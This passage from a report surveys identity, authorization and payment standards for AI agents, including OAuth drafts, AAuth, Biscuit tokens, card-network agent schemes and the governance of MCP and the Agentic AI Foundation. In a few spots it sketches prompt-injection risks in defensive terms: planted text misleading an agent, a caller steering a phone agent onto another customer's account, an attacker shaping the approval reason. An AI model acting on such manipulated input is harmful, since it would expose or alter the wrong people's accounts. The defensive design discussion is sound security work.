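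Mastercard's scheme, Agent Pay, relies more on the payment to identify the agent. Mastercard registers each agent and issues it an "agentic token", a substitute card number that only that agent may use, within limits the customer has approved. Mastercard vouches for the agent and can refuse the payment if a different program presents the token. This gives some protection even to small shops that can't check signatures. Mastercard also uses Web Bot Auth to help shops recognise agents before they reach the checkout.

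Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) focuses on proving what the buyer approved. The version launched in September 2025 does this with signed records called mandates. If the employee is present, the shop signs the contents of the basket and the employee approves that exact purchase with a key on their device. If not, the employee signs instructions in advance, such as "500 large boxes, no more than €200, before Friday". Payment can be by card or another method.

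In the launch version of AP2, shops and payment companies were to keep their own lists of the agents they accept, rather than rely on Google or a card network to judge every agent. The employee's signature shows that the employee approved the purchase, but it doesn't show that the agent is reliable.

| Scheme | Who vouches for the agent | What the shop can check |
|---|---|---|
| Web Bot Auth | Nobody; the owner of the address vouches only for the key | Which address the signing key belongs to |
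| Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol | Visa | A signature from an agent Visa has approved |
| Mastercard's Agent Pay | Mastercard | A payment token tied to a registered agent |
| Google's AP2 | Each shop or payment company, through its own list | A mandate showing what the buyer approved |

A purchase could combine several of these. The Summary Agent might use Web Bot Auth to browse, an AP2 mandate to record the employee's approval and a Mastercard token to pay. PYMNTS's *The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards* (2026) warns merchants not to wait for a single protocol to win, because that probably won't happen. There is more competition over who approves agents. An agent's maker may need to satisfy Visa, Mastercard and each delivery network separately, which is manageable for OpenAI but a lot of work for the manufacturer's small software team.

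In September 2026, Visa, Mastercard and the payments company Ant International launched a joint "Know-Your-Agent" framework. The Straits Times' *Visa, Mastercard and Ant International team up on AI agent trust framework* (2026) says the framework aims to set common standards for identifying and verifying agents, while each network keeps its own risk controls. An agent's maker might then prepare its evidence once for both networks, but Visa could still refuse an agent that Mastercard accepts.

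*Mastercard and Visa want AI bots at checkout* (Sataua, 2026) finds that payment companies are competing to shape AI shopping while many consumers hesitate to let agents spend their money. If shoppers insist on approving each order themselves, the shop needs less assurance about the agent, and proof of the buyer's approval matters more.

### Who decides which agents to recognise?

Cloudflare estimates that about a fifth of websites use its network, so an agent it doesn't recognise may have trouble at many unrelated sites at once. Tech Policy Press' *Cloudflare's troubling shift from guardian to gatekeeper* points out that each website used to decide for itself which bots to block, whereas Cloudflare maintains one list of AI bots to block and can change it unilaterally. The article suggests that a new crawler competing with one of Cloudflare's partners could end up on that list, though this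 conflict of interest is hypothetical.

Cloudflare now does business with both sides of the transactions it filters. It sells website owners tools to block agents or charge them for access, and it also runs browsers for agents. In August 2026 it announced wallets for agents, along with an optional identity (Manic, 2026, *Cloudflare Gives AI Agents Wallets That Pay For What They Access*). However, it gives its own browser service a bot score of 1, which marks the traffic as automated instead of letting it pass as human.

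In *Web Bot Auth, not for agents*, Nemethi (2025) supports signing every request but objects to a design that makes Cloudflare the arbiter and the main way in. Nemethi also has an interest in the matter, as a contributor to a site that promotes its own verification scheme for agents.

Cloudflare replies that websites should be able to choose whose judgement to trust. Its October 2025 proposal describes registries, which are lists of addresses where agents publish their keys. Anyone can write a registry, and any website can import one. For example, a trade association could publish a list of agents that buy packaging, and shops that sell boxes could use it. According to the summary in sysdesign-wiki's *Cloudflare — Moving past bots vs. humans* (2026), the company also argued in April 2026 that the web needs anonymous but accountable access without a single gatekeeper. In July, Cloudflare's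 *Your site, your rules* (2026) announced that all the company's customers could manage search, agent and training bots separately.

This is a good answer for the signature format. Cloudflare and Google employees wrote the draft, but the working group now controls it. Any site or rival delivery network can check a signature without paying Cloudflare or asking its permission.

It is less convincing on the list of approved agents. The working group's charter, IETF's *Web Bot Auth (webbotauth)*, excludes tracking or assigning reputation to particular bots, and the registry format is still an individual proposal that the group has not adopted. Meanwhile, Cloudflare is doing more of the judging. Its *Continuous accountability for Verified bots* (2026) introduces continuous checks on whether approved bots follow a site's published crawling rules and slow down when told to. These tests are sensible,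 and judging bots by their behaviour partly answers Cooper's objection, but Cloudflare still chooses and runs the tests.

If Cloudflare left the Summary Agent off its list, the agent's signature would still be valid, and each of the ten box shops could write a rule to admit it. But the owners would first have to hear of the agent, decide to trust it and find the right setting, so most would probably keep Cloudflare's default.

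## A new protocol or extensions to OAuth: the competing drafts

Registration, single sign-on and signed requests each give the Summary Agent part of what it needs. The people writing agent standards disagree about whether to combine these parts, extend OAuth or start again. By August 2026, individuals had proposed more than 70 drafts to the IETF's OAuth working group alone, according to Duende's *OAuth Identity Chaining, Transaction Tokens & HITL* (2026). The IETF's minutes (2026) of a June meeting show that the group sorted the agent drafts by subject and noted that several people were using the same acronym, AIP. Flanagan (2026) complains in *Do We Need New Protocols, or Better Architecture?* that two unrelated drafts also share the name AAuth.

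### AIMS: combining existing standards

*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) proposes no new protocol. It treats an agent as a workload (a running program) that consults a language model in a loop, so a company can identify an agent much as it identifies its other programs. The paper's Agent Identity Management System (AIMS) is a list of necessary jobs, such as naming the agent, giving it credentials, deciding what it may do and cutting off its access. One product could do them all, or several could share them.

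The case for building on OAuth rests mostly on experience. IDPro's *Assembly Required*, written from the draft authors' side, argues that the industry has an "assembly gap" because new proposals kept reinventing token formats and credential handling that already worked. MCP's history supports the argument. Its maintainers spent more than a year adding protections that established OAuth systems already had, and anyone designing a new protocol would probably have to relearn some of those lessons.

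Descriptions of the draft's status conflict because the status changed. The draft by Kasselman and colleagues was last revised on 6 July 2026 and was still an individual submission in August. Its IETF record, last updated on 9 September, shows that a working group had adopted it and replaced it with the group's own version, draft-ietf-wimse-aims.

The group that adopted it, Workload Identity in Multi-System Environments (WIMSE), is turning the ideas behind SPIFFE into IETF documents. One of its credentials, the workload identity token, ties the agent's name to a public key. The agent can use the matching private key to sign a short-lived proof for each request, identifying the service it is for. This helps where a gateway ends the encrypted connection and opens a new one, because the service behind the gateway never receives the certificate an agent would use for mutual TLS.

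For the sales summary, AIMS would work like this:

1. The manufacturer's platform checks which program is running and where, then issues the agent a key and a short-lived credential.
2. The employee approves access to the sales system in an ordinary OAuth login. The agent redeems the code, using its new credential in place of a stored secret.
3. The sales system receives an access token with the agent as "client_id" and the employee as "sub", and returns the record.
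4. The agent exchanges its token for a signed grant addressed to the distributor's authorization server. It trades that grant for a token that works at the tracker. An ID-JAG is one form of this grant.
5. The agent presents the new token to the tracker and posts the summary.

The tracker may itself consist of several programs. One receives the request, another looks up the project and a third writes the entry. If they pass the agent's access token along, anyone who finds it in a log could use it for a different request. To prevent this, the tracker can swap it for a transaction token, which another IETF draft defines. A simplified one might look like this:

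```json
{
  "aud": "internal.distributor.example",
  "txn": "b61f-2208",
  "sub": "employee@manufacturer.example",
  "scope": "post-summary",
  "exp": 1796470875,
  "tctx": { "project": "spring-orders" },
  "rctx": { "req_ip": "203.0.113.24" }
}
```

The "txn" line identifies this one transaction, "tctx" fixes its details, and "rctx" records where the request came from. A thief couldn't use the token to post to another project or present it to the tracker as an access token.

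Kasselman and colleagues also forbid giving the language model any credentials, so planted text can't make it reveal them. Their draft doesn't cover how to turn an instruction like "post a summary" into a list of permissions, nor does it define a common format for access policy. An authorization server can send an approval request to the employee's phone, but the protocol for this assumes that the client requests approval at the start, and they acknowledge that it works poorly for approvals in the middle of a task.

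A bigger weakness is that some of the "existing standards" are unfinished. API Evangelist, a site that follows API specifications, reports that WIMSE's architecture draft has been through eight revisions since April 2024 and that none of the group's documents has yet become a published standard. Proposals that combine standards also differ in which ones they use. On 6 July, the day of the AIMS draft's last individual revision, *AI Agent Authorization Integration Framework* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proposed a different set of OAuth extensions, including evidence of the user's consent and delegation over several hops. Parecki is a co-author of both drafts.

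### Agents that work for nobody in particular

AIMS has already led to a more specific proposal. Suppose the manufacturer runs fifty agents on Anthropic's platform. Every night, one of them checks the distributor's tracker for late orders on its own behalf, with no employee involved. Normally an administrator at the distributor would have to set up each agent separately.

*Workload Authorization Grant* (Carleton, 2026) applies AIMS to platforms that host many agents for each customer. The distributor would configure its authorization server once to trust the platform's issuer for the manufacturer. Any of the fifty agents could then request a token by presenting a signed grant with its own permanent identifier. The server must not reject an agent merely because it is new, but the distributor's policy determines what access the agent gets.

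Carleton, who works for Anthropic, wrote the first version alone in August. The current version, whose authors include Nick Steele of OpenAI, Parecki and Campbell (2026), leaves access on behalf of a user out of scope. It remains an individual draft, but Anthropic has begun beta support for it, as Pogorelec (2026) reported on 9 December in *Anthropic tests giving Claude agents their own credentials*. The arrangement saves the distributor forty-nine setups and makes the AI platform an identity provider for the agents it hosts.

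### Hardt's AAuth: a new protocol

Dick Hardt, who edited the OAuth 2.0 standard, thinks agents justify a protocol of their own. OAuth was designed around registered clients, bearer tokens and a person at a browser, and each can be a poor fit for an agent. Separate documents now fix each of these problems, but a developer has to choose the right ones and combine them correctly. Zhou and colleagues found flaws in MCP servers' OAuth logins, which is some evidence in favor of a protocol with fewer options.

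Hardt (2026), in *AAuth Protocol*, describes four ways for a service to handle an agent. The service can rely on the agent's identity alone, or manage permission itself. It can also accept the word of a server that represents the user. In the fullest version, a server on the distributor's side deals with the one representing the user. The tracker request would then go roughly like this:

1. The agent signs its request to the tracker and attaches an agent token, which connects its name to its key.
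2. The tracker refuses, but returns a resource token, a signed statement of which service is asking and what access it requires.
3. The agent takes the resource token to the server that represents the employee. If the employee has to approve, this server returns an address where the agent can check for an answer later.
4. Once the employee approves, the two servers agree on the access, and the agent receives an auth token that works only with its own key.
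5. The agent repeats the request with the auth token and a new signature.

In shortened form, the last request might look like this:

```http
POST /summaries HTTP/1.1
Host: tracker.distributor.example
Signature-Key: sig=jwt;jwt="AUTH_TOKEN"
Signature-Input: sig=("@method" "@authority" "@path"
    "signature-key");created=1796470800
Signature: sig=:mB41c0...:
```

Someone who stole the auth token would also need the agent's private key to use it. The resource token helps against the fake Spotify server that asks for access to Google Drive, because the server that handles approval receives a signed statement from the service that is actually asking. Under OAuth, the same protection depends on the authorization server reading the "resource" parameter. The protocol also covers waiting for approval, so a job that starts at three in the morning can pause until the employee wakes up.

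These benefits require more work from the distributor, whose tracker has to issue resource tokens and check a signature on every request. Most login products can't yet do either. Hardt presents AAuth as a complement to OAuth, so a service could offer both, but it would have to maintain both. Adoption is at an early stage. A copy of the project's introduction on Ecosyste.ms lists implementations in TypeScript, Python and Java, two of them written by the same developer. The design has also changed quickly. In April 2026 Hardt described three kinds of token and a single token endpoint. By August the draft was at revision 10 and was organised around the four kinds of access.

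Flanagan reports that the draft is now an input to work at the OpenID Foundation, the industry body behind OpenID Connect. The Foundation may use all, some or none of it.

### The other AAuth: an OAuth extension for phone calls

Rosenberg and White's *AAuth* (2025) addresses a narrower problem. An AI agent answering a company's phone has to look up accounts or change orders, but it can't show callers a login page. Older phone bots avoided the login by using a service account with access to every customer's data. The bot's code collected identifying details, found the matching customer and put that customer's number in each request. This is dangerous with a language model in charge, because the model could invent a customer number, or a caller could manipulate it into using someone else's, and it could then act on the wrong account.

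In a variation on the sales summary example, the employee is driving, phones the distributor's support line and asks the agent there to post the summary. The agent asks for the employee's full name, date of birth and the last four digits of an identity number, and sends them to the distributor's authorization server. If they match one person, the server issues a token that works only for that person's account. If the model mishears the date of birth, the details will probably match nobody and the server won't issue a token.

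The method is safer when fewer of the possible combinations belong to real people. If the distributor has records for 100,000 people, with birth dates spread over 70 years, there are about 25,000 possible dates and 10,000 possible sets of four digits, or 250 million combinations. A random wrong combination would match somebody about once in 2,500 tries, and adding a name makes a match much rarer. But models don't make random errors. Rosenberg and White point out that a model may supply a famous person's birthday from its training data. The method also does little to stop a caller who has bought someone else's details, an old weakness of telephone support.

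For more sensitive actions, the agent can ask a human member of staff to approve:

```http
POST /agent_authorization HTTP/1.1
Host: login.distributor.example
Authorization: Basic ...

grant_type=urn:ietf:params:oauth:grant-type:agent_authorization
&scope=urn:tracker:post-summary
&reason=Caller wants to post this week's sales summary
```

The server returns a code, and in the sample messages the agent then checks back every five seconds for up to ten minutes. Meanwhile, the server shows the staff member the agent's reason, word for word, and the tracker's own description of the permission. The tracker's description matters because an attacker could influence the model to write a misleading reason.

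This approach requires less change to existing systems than Hardt's, since the result is an ordinary OAuth token. The approval step comes from an earlier *AAuth* draft (White, 2025), which took it from the part of OAuth that lets people connect a television to a streaming account. However, the draft leaves out the central part of the proposal, the exchange of personal details for a token, and has the words "Details to be filled in" in its place. Rosenberg and White last revised the draft in October 2025, and it expired in April 2026.

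### Credentials the agent carries

In all the designs described so far, a server issues a new token when the agent needs to call a new service. An agent could instead carry a credential that any service can check itself. Many such proposals use decentralised identifiers (DIDs), a web standard for names that lead to public keys. One kind of DID points to a file on a domain, much like a Client ID Metadata Document, and another contains the key itself. The manufacturer signs a statement about the agent, the agent proves that it holds the right key, and the distributor checks both without contacting the manufacturer's login system.

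A DID establishes whose key it is but doesn't limit what the holder may do, so the agent also needs a token that carries permissions. Prakash's Agent Identity Protocol, one of several proposals with that name, shows how such a token can work. For longer chains it uses Biscuit, an open token format made of signed blocks. In simplified form, the Summary Agent might hand a second agent this:

```
Block 1, signed by the manufacturer
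  holder:  summary-agent
  user:    employee@manufacturer.example
  may:     read-record, post-summary
  until:   09:30

Block 2, added by the Summary Agent
  holder:  posting-agent
  may:     post-summary
  until:   09:05
```

The tracker applies both blocks, so the posting agent can post a summary until 09:05 but can't read any records. The agent could add a third block with tighter limits, but it can't remove or loosen the earlier ones without breaking the signatures. Each block therefore limits the ones after it, which the list of actors in OAuth's token exchange doesn't do.

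Speed doesn't seem to be an obstacle. Prakash reports that checking a simple token took 0.049 milliseconds in a Rust version. In a test with several agents running on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, the protocol added 2.35 milliseconds, or 0.086% of the total time. It also rejected all 600 attempted attacks, although a designer's own tests can cover only attacks the designer thought of.

The harder problem is deciding whose tokens to trust. A valid signature shows that the manufacturer issued the token, but the distributor still has to decide whether to accept that manufacturer's tokens. With single sign-on, the distributor has already made that decision. Several members of the OAuth group are also wary of DIDs. The IETF's minutes (2025) record a discussion of whether to mention them in a draft about digital credentials. Mike Jones, a co-author of the token exchange standard, wanted to keep them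 out, and Andy Barlow thought they would make the draft "more complex and confusing". Another participant considered ordinary X.509 certificates good enough. These objections concerned one draft that isn't specifically about agents, but they suggest that an agent standard built on DIDs would have trouble winning the group's support.

### The four designs on the sales summary

| Design | Whom the distributor has to trust | What somebody has to deploy | Who can narrow access at each hop | How access ends |
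|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIMS | The manufacturer's identity provider or authorization server | Workload credentials at the manufacturer; support for cross-company grants at the distributor | An authorization server, in a new token | Tokens expire and the server refuses new ones; services can subscribe to warnings |
| Hardt's AAuth | The agent's key and the server that represents the employee | Signature checks and resource tokens at the tracker; a server for the employee | A server, in a new token for each service | Tokens expire and the server refuses new ones |
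| Rosenberg and White's AAuth | The agent that collects the caller's details, and its own records | A new kind of request at the distributor's authorization server | Nobody; the draft covers one hop | The sample approval token expires after 15 minutes |
| Credentials the agent carries | The manufacturer's signing key | Software to check tokens, and a list of trusted issuers | The agent itself, without a server | Tokens expire, or services check a list of cancelled ones |

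For longer chains, the main choice is between AIMS and credentials the agent carries. If the Summary Agent divides its work among twenty other agents and each calls three services, AIMS would need up to sixty new tokens from authorization servers. With Biscuit tokens, the Summary Agent could write the twenty restrictions itself, even during an outage at the login system. But requiring new tokens also lets the servers refuse the remaining ones if the security team closes the employee's account halfway through the job, whereas agents already carrying valid credentials can continue until those expire or the services learn of the cancellation.

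Under AIMS, such news can travel faster through the Shared Signals Framework, an OpenID Foundation standard for sending warnings such as "this account is closed". A service that receives a warning must stop relying on the old token, but Kasselman and colleagues make subscribing to these warnings optional. Services that don't subscribe again rely mainly on short token lifetimes for protection.

None of the four sets what Surapani and colleagues call aggregation bounds, limits on the combined effect of many permitted actions. They consider this one of the two most important gaps still open. An agent with permission to read one customer record at a time could read 50,000 in a row, with a valid token each time.

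### Whose products would each design favour?

The AIMS draft has six authors, who work for Defakto Security, which sells identities for running programs, Amazon Web Services, the network-security company Zscaler, Ping Identity, OpenAI and Okta. Their employers have products at stake, though that doesn't make their technical arguments wrong. Under AIMS, Amazon could keep issuing credentials to the agents on its computers, and Okta and Ping could keep issuing access tokens. Defakto could supply identities to customers who don't want to rely on a cloud provider's own. Keeping this division of work also benefits customers who have already paid for these systems. A small newcomer may implement the same documents for free, but there are a great many of them.

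Hardt's employer, Hellō, runs a login service. AAuth needs a server to represent each user, a role that Hellō, Okta or the user's employer could fill. Rosenberg works for Five9, which sells software for customer support lines, and White for Bitwave, which makes accounting software for digital assets. Their draft would leave the decision about access with the company that answers the phone. It would also make an AI agent from a supplier such as Five9 easier to approve, because the agent would no longer need an account that can reach every customer. Credentials that agents carry would give identity vendors the smallest role, since the manufacturer could hold its own signing key. The manufacturer would then have to protect that key, and many companies would probably pay a vendor to do it.

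### The meetings in autumn 2026

The OAuth group held online meetings in September and scheduled more for October. *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become* (Flanagan, 2026) describes one on 14 September about how to stop thieves using stolen tokens. OAuth already has DPoP (Demonstrating Proof of Possession), in which the client signs a small record of each request's HTTP method and address. A new draft would use HTTP Message Signatures, which Web Bot Auth and Hardt's AAuth also use. These signatures can also cover the request's contents, which DPoP leaves unsigned.

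If the group adopts the new method, an agent could use much the same signing code for public websites and OAuth services, and AAuth would lose part of its advantage. The argument against adoption is that DPoP is a published standard with working software, and a second method could divide developers. Work on DPoP also continues. On 3 December, the group's co-chair, Shekh-Yusef (2026), in *Cal for adoption*, asked members whether to take on a draft that would let an authorization server announce that it requires DPoP.

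At IETF 127 in San Francisco in November, the OAuth and WIMSE groups met together. Flanagan reports a discussion of whether a client ID identifies a piece of software or one running copy of it. A Client ID Metadata Document gives every copy of the Summary Agent the same ID, so the distributor can't use that ID to block only the copy that a planted instruction has misled. According to its June minutes, the OAuth group had asked whether it could use WIMSE identities for agents "and be done", and had also noted that a running copy might need its own identifier. When one agent starts another, the tracker may need to identify the agent that is calling, the one that started it, or neither.

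An exploratory session the same week, called AUDIT, covered how to trace what agents do and on whose authority. In May, Kuehlewind and Birkholz (2026) had proposed in *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions* that audit records connect the user's intent with the authority an agent received and its actions. In the sales summary example, such a record would help the manufacturer find out why an agent posted the wrong customer's figures. But if the distributor could read the record too, the employee's instructions might reveal which customers the manufacturer was worried about losing.

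## Who controls the specifications

Suppose the manufacturer's developers want each running copy of the Summary Agent to have its own ID, which a Client ID Metadata Document doesn't provide. They could take a proposal to MCP, the IETF or the OpenID Foundation. All three accept ideas from outsiders and publish their specifications for anyone to read and use, but each has its own way of deciding.

### A proposal at MCP

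Model Context Protocol (2025) introduced Specification Enhancement Proposals (SEPs) in July 2025 as a way for anyone to suggest a change to MCP. Proposers had to open an issue on the code-sharing site GitHub, then find a maintainer to sponsor their idea.

Model Context Protocol's six core maintainers and two lead maintainers meet every two weeks to discuss and vote on proposals. Under the project's rules, the lead maintainers can veto any decision, and they appoint and remove the core maintainers. The project calls the lead maintainers' role "Benevolent Dictator for Life", a half-joking title borrowed from other open-source projects. The lead maintainers are supposed to step in only when the core maintainers can't agree or a governance decision is contested, and to explain their reasons in public.

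Joining the group that votes takes much longer than filing a proposal. Model Context Protocol requires two to three months of steady contributions before someone can become a "member" and submit edits to the specification directly. Becoming a maintainer takes at least six more months, and becoming a core maintainer normally takes another six. A developer who started in January 2027 could expect to gain a vote in March or April 2028 at the earliest, unless the lead maintainers appointed them directly.

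### The same proposal at the IETF and the OpenID Foundation

At the IETF, the developers could upload an Internet-Draft the same afternoon, but it would have no formal standing until a working group adopted it, and it would compete with dozens of others for the OAuth group's attention. The IETF has no members and holds no formal votes, so a group's chairs judge whether it has reached "rough consensus", which means it has dealt with the objections, even if some people still disagree. The whole IETF can then comment before its steering group approves the document, and anyone can appeal.

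This process is open but slow. The ID-JAG draft took fourteen months to go from Parecki and McGuinness's first version to a working group draft, and it was still unfinished more than a year later.

An IETF decision can also matter less than MCP's choice of which IETF documents to use. MCP's authorization rules work as a profile, a document that specifies which options of a flexible standard people must use. MCP's maintainers have already demoted Dynamic Client Registration, a published IETF standard. The manufacturer's developers might define their identifier at the IETF and still need MCP's eight maintainers to adopt it before most agents would support it.

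Anyone can join an OpenID Foundation working group for free after signing a patent agreement, but the Foundation's members vote on whether to approve the finished specification. The Foundation also has a community group on AI and identity, which discusses problems and organises tests. To turn an idea into a specification, developers would have to persuade a working group to take it on.

The three bodies also have different rules about money, patents and names:

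| Body | What money buys | Patents | Names and marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCP, in the Agentic AI Foundation | Seats on the foundation's board and committees, but no vote on the specification | Contributions come under the Apache 2.0 licence, which includes a patent licence | A Linux Foundation entity owns the name |
| IETF | Nothing directly; employers pay for staff time and travel | Participants must disclose relevant patents they know about, but need not license them for free | No mark for products that comply |
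| OpenID Foundation | A vote on specifications; the largest sponsors also get board seats | Contributors promise not to enforce necessary patents against people who implement the specification | Products that pass its tests can call themselves "OpenID Certified" |

The Apache licence was written for software, which makes it a slightly awkward fit for a protocol. It is less clear how far its patent licence protects someone who reads the specification and writes a program from scratch. None of the three sets of rules binds a patent holder who never took part.

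### What moved to the Agentic AI Foundation

Anthropic owned MCP until 9 December 2025, when it gave the protocol to the new Agentic AI Foundation, a fund within the Linux Foundation. The other co-founders were Block, which contributed its open-source agent goose, and OpenAI, which contributed AGENTS.md, a format for giving instructions to coding agents.

The foundation's board decides how to spend money, whom to recruit and which new projects to accept, but each project keeps control of its technical direction. Model Context Protocol (2025) stated at the time, "For MCP little changes," and the same maintainers went on making decisions through the same process.

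The Agentic AI Foundation guarantees each Platinum member a board seat. Platinum membership costs $350,000, or $370,000 for a company that doesn't already belong to the Linux Foundation, and the foundation has no more places to sell. mcp.directory's *MCP Foundation 2026* lists the eight Platinum members as Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI.

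Gold members pay $200,000 or more and elect someone to a shared seat. Silver members pay between $5,000 and $95,000, depending on size, and can join working groups and nominate people for committees. Non-profits, universities and government bodies can join free as non-voting Associates. The foundation had 305 members by October 2026, according to Agentic AI Foundation (2026).

Nalley (2026) explains in *AAIF's First Quarter Success Story* that the eight Platinum members of the Agentic AI Foundation also fill its Technical Committee, with one seat each. Nalley, who works for Amazon Web Services, chairs the board. Under the foundation's intake rules, a new project needs the votes of more than half the committee, which means at least five of the eight members, and then the board's approval.

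The foundation also has a working group on identity and trust. In May 2026 the group's leaders came from IBM and SAP, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *Working Groups*, and its subjects included delegation and identity across companies. It can send proposals to the board and the Technical Committee, but neither can order MCP's maintainers to adopt them. Pineda (2026) admits in *A Stronger Voice* that, even for paying members, the route from wanting to contribute to actually contributing had "stayed foggy".

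Google launched A2A in April 2025 and gave it to the Linux Foundation that June. On 17 August 2026, Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026) announced A2A's move to the AAIF, and ten days later A2A Protocol's *A New Chapter for A2A* (2026) confirmed that the AAIF had accepted it as a "Growth Stage" project. The move brought the two main agent protocols into the same foundation but, as Trent points out, it didn't really change who owned the A2A specification, because the Linux Foundation hosted it before and after.

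They still had very different rules. A2A Protocol's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Governance*, in the version used before the move, gave eight companies one seat each on the steering committee: Google, Microsoft, Cisco, Amazon Web Services, Salesforce, ServiceNow, SAP and IBM. Each could replace its representative at any time. Four members made a quorum, and a majority of those present decided most questions, so three companies could carry a vote if only four attended. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had a seat. The rules called for a new arrangement eighteen months after the project began, which would be late December 2026, unless the committee chose another date.

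### Who employs MCP's maintainers

MCP reserves no seats for companies. Maintainers serve as individuals and keep their posts when they change jobs. Model Context Protocol says one reason for this rule is to prevent capture by any single organisation.

The maintainers do have employers, though. Those of six of them appear in Model Context Protocol's *January MCP Core Maintainer Update* (2026), in Nalley's February report, or in both places where the two overlap; Model Context Protocol (2026) gave the other two in April:

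| Employer | Lead maintainers | Core maintainers |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | David Soria Parra, Den Delimarsky | Peter Alexander, Paul Carleton |
| Amazon Web Services | | Clare Liguori |
| Google | | Kurtis Van Gent |
| Microsoft | | Caitie McCaffrey |
| OpenAI | | Nick Cooper |

Anthropic gave away MCP but still employs half the people who decide what goes into it, including both who hold a veto. Delimarsky worked at Microsoft before joining Anthropic. Maintainers keep their posts when they change employers, so a company can gain influence over MCP by hiring another company's maintainer, without a vote. Anthropic could lose influence the same way if a lead maintainer left for Google.

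### Does a neutral foundation prevent capture?

A2A's backers include direct competitors, and the Agentic AI Foundation doubts that they would all keep supporting the protocol if one of them controlled it. The foundation also promises developers that a protocol they depend on won't be subject to one vendor's product decisions.

The legal side of this argument is strong, because Anthropic can't take back the MCP name or put future versions under a closed licence on its own. If the project went badly wrong, unhappy companies could copy the specification and continue it under another name, but they would have to persuade the makers of Claude, ChatGPT and other popular clients to support the copy.

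Nalley also credits the move with letting Anthropic and OpenAI jointly develop MCP Apps, an extension that lets tools display charts and forms inside a chat. This claim is less convincing, because ChatGPT already supported MCP while Anthropic still owned it. The extension also came out only seven weeks after the transfer, so much of the work had probably begun earlier.

The promise about product decisions is harder to keep, because the foundation deliberately has no power over technical decisions. If the lead maintainers vetoed the manufacturer's per-copy identifier because it would be a nuisance to build into Claude, neither the board nor a Gold member that had paid $200,000 could reverse the veto. The remaining checks are public criticism and the other maintainers.

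The four maintainers from companies other than Anthropic have some power over MCP's governance rules. Changing those rules requires the support of two-thirds of the core maintainers and the approval of the Linux Foundation entity that owns the project. Anthropic's staff would need at least two votes from other companies, whether or not the two leads count towards the two-thirds. But only a lead maintainer can propose a change, so the other companies' maintainers can't start a vote to abolish the veto.

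MCP's first authorization design suited client makers, but the project soon replaced it, so Anthropic doesn't seem to have gotten its way. Parecki, who did much to bring about the change, works for Okta and isn't a core maintainer. Okta gained its influence by employing someone who could spend years writing identity standards and arguing for them in public.

At the IETF, too, the manufacturer's developers can join every OAuth discussion for free, but they also have a sales agent to maintain, which limits their time for standards work. Parecki co-wrote the drafts on metadata documents, ID-JAGs, AIMS and the Workload Authorization Grant, and the other AIMS co-authors also work for suppliers. Most of the proposals would be worse without their expertise, but relying on it means that suppliers define the problems as well as the solutions.

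Control by suppliers as a group seems a bigger risk than control by Anthropic alone. All eight of MCP's leading maintainers work for an AI laboratory or a hyperscaler. Under the project's rules, core maintainers choosing new colleagues should consider whether the group reflects companies that use MCP in production. JPMorgan Chase and American Express help elect a board member as Gold members of the foundation, but no core maintainer works for a bank or manufacturer. If every supplier would rather not do the extra work of identifying each running copy, none has a commercial reason to object when the proposal stalls.

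### Conformance tests

Customers also need to know whether products follow the specification, whoever writes it. A vendor can honestly claim to "support OAuth" after implementing only part of it. For example, an authorization server may accept MCP's required "resource" parameter but ignore it.

A conformance test checks such claims with a program that plays the other side of the exchange. It sends some requests that should succeed and others that should fail. Tests for the rules in the sales summary example might include these:

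| What the test program does | What the product should do |
|---|---|
| Sends the tracker a token meant for the payroll system | Refuse it |
| Starts a login with a redirect address that is missing from the client's document | Stop the login |
| Returns a login code to the agent with the wrong issuer | Discard the code |
| Presents an ID-JAG that names a different client | Refuse to issue a token |

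The failures are especially useful because ordinary use rarely reveals them. A tracker that never checks audiences works normally until somebody sends it a stolen token. Tests also help a manufacturer that wants to change suppliers, because if two authorization servers pass the same suite, the manufacturer has reason to expect its agent to work with either.

A pass applies only to the version and settings that the vendor tested, and an administrator can later turn off a check. A pass also doesn't cover features outside the specification, such as Microsoft's Conditional Access rules.

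Trademarks can give vendors a reason to take the tests. An open licence lets anyone use a project's code and make almost any claim about the result, but the owner of the project's name can reserve it for products that pass. The Linux Foundation offers its projects a programme like this to ensure that products sold as compatible are compatible. The foundation's *Open Source Communities and Trademarks* explains that a Linux Foundation entity owns the mark and works out the rules for its use with the project's community. The OpenID Foundation has certified OpenID Connect products since 2015. Vendors run its test suite themselves and submit the results.

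Access to the tests also matters, because if large suppliers saw a test suite months before everyone else, they could fix their failures in private, while a startup would learn of its own on the day of publication. In April 2026, the Agentic AI Foundation's *Members* listed early access to conformance programmes among the benefits of Gold membership. The current list promises early access to "initiatives and ecosystem reports" and no longer mentions conformance.

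### The interoperability event in Las Vegas

An interoperability test connects two real products to each other, rather than one product to a test program. The OpenID Foundation organised one for MCP around the Gartner Identity & Access Management Summit in Las Vegas in December 2026. Entry was free and open to any vendor that signed up by 10 August.

The tests closely resemble the sales summary. An MCP client identifies itself with a Client ID Metadata Document, gets an OAuth token and calls a server inside its own company. It then uses an ID-JAG to reach an MCP server at another company, without asking the user to log in again. Participants could provide the client, the identity provider, the authorization server, the MCP server or a gateway between them.

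Each participant had to show one successful test with one partner by 16 October and could add more until the summit. This is a low bar, because if five clients and five authorization servers took part, a vendor could qualify after testing one of the 25 possible pairs. Both partners also had to agree on a result before submitting it, which guards against false claims but might discourage vendors from reporting failures.

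The Foundation planned to combine the results into a public record of which products worked together, and to have Atul Tulshibagwale of the security company CrowdStrike and Erik Wahlström of Gartner present the results at the summit. The most useful entries would show several competing identity providers issuing ID-JAGs that the same service accepts, which would be the first good evidence that customers have a choice besides Okta.

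### Governments

Flanagan (2026), in *W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards*, finds that the two bodies' AI work overlaps less than the number of new groups suggests. She also lists ISO and the ITU, a United Nations agency, among the organisations working on AI standards. National governments have mostly left the design of agent authentication to industry.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has tried to coordinate that work. It launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026, and its cybersecurity centre published a concept paper on agent identity and authorization the same month. The paper asked for comments on a possible demonstration project built on existing standards, including OAuth, OpenID Connect, SPIFFE and MCP. In August, *Back to the Future* (Fisher, 2026) argued on NIST's blog that agents need a strong identity foundation.

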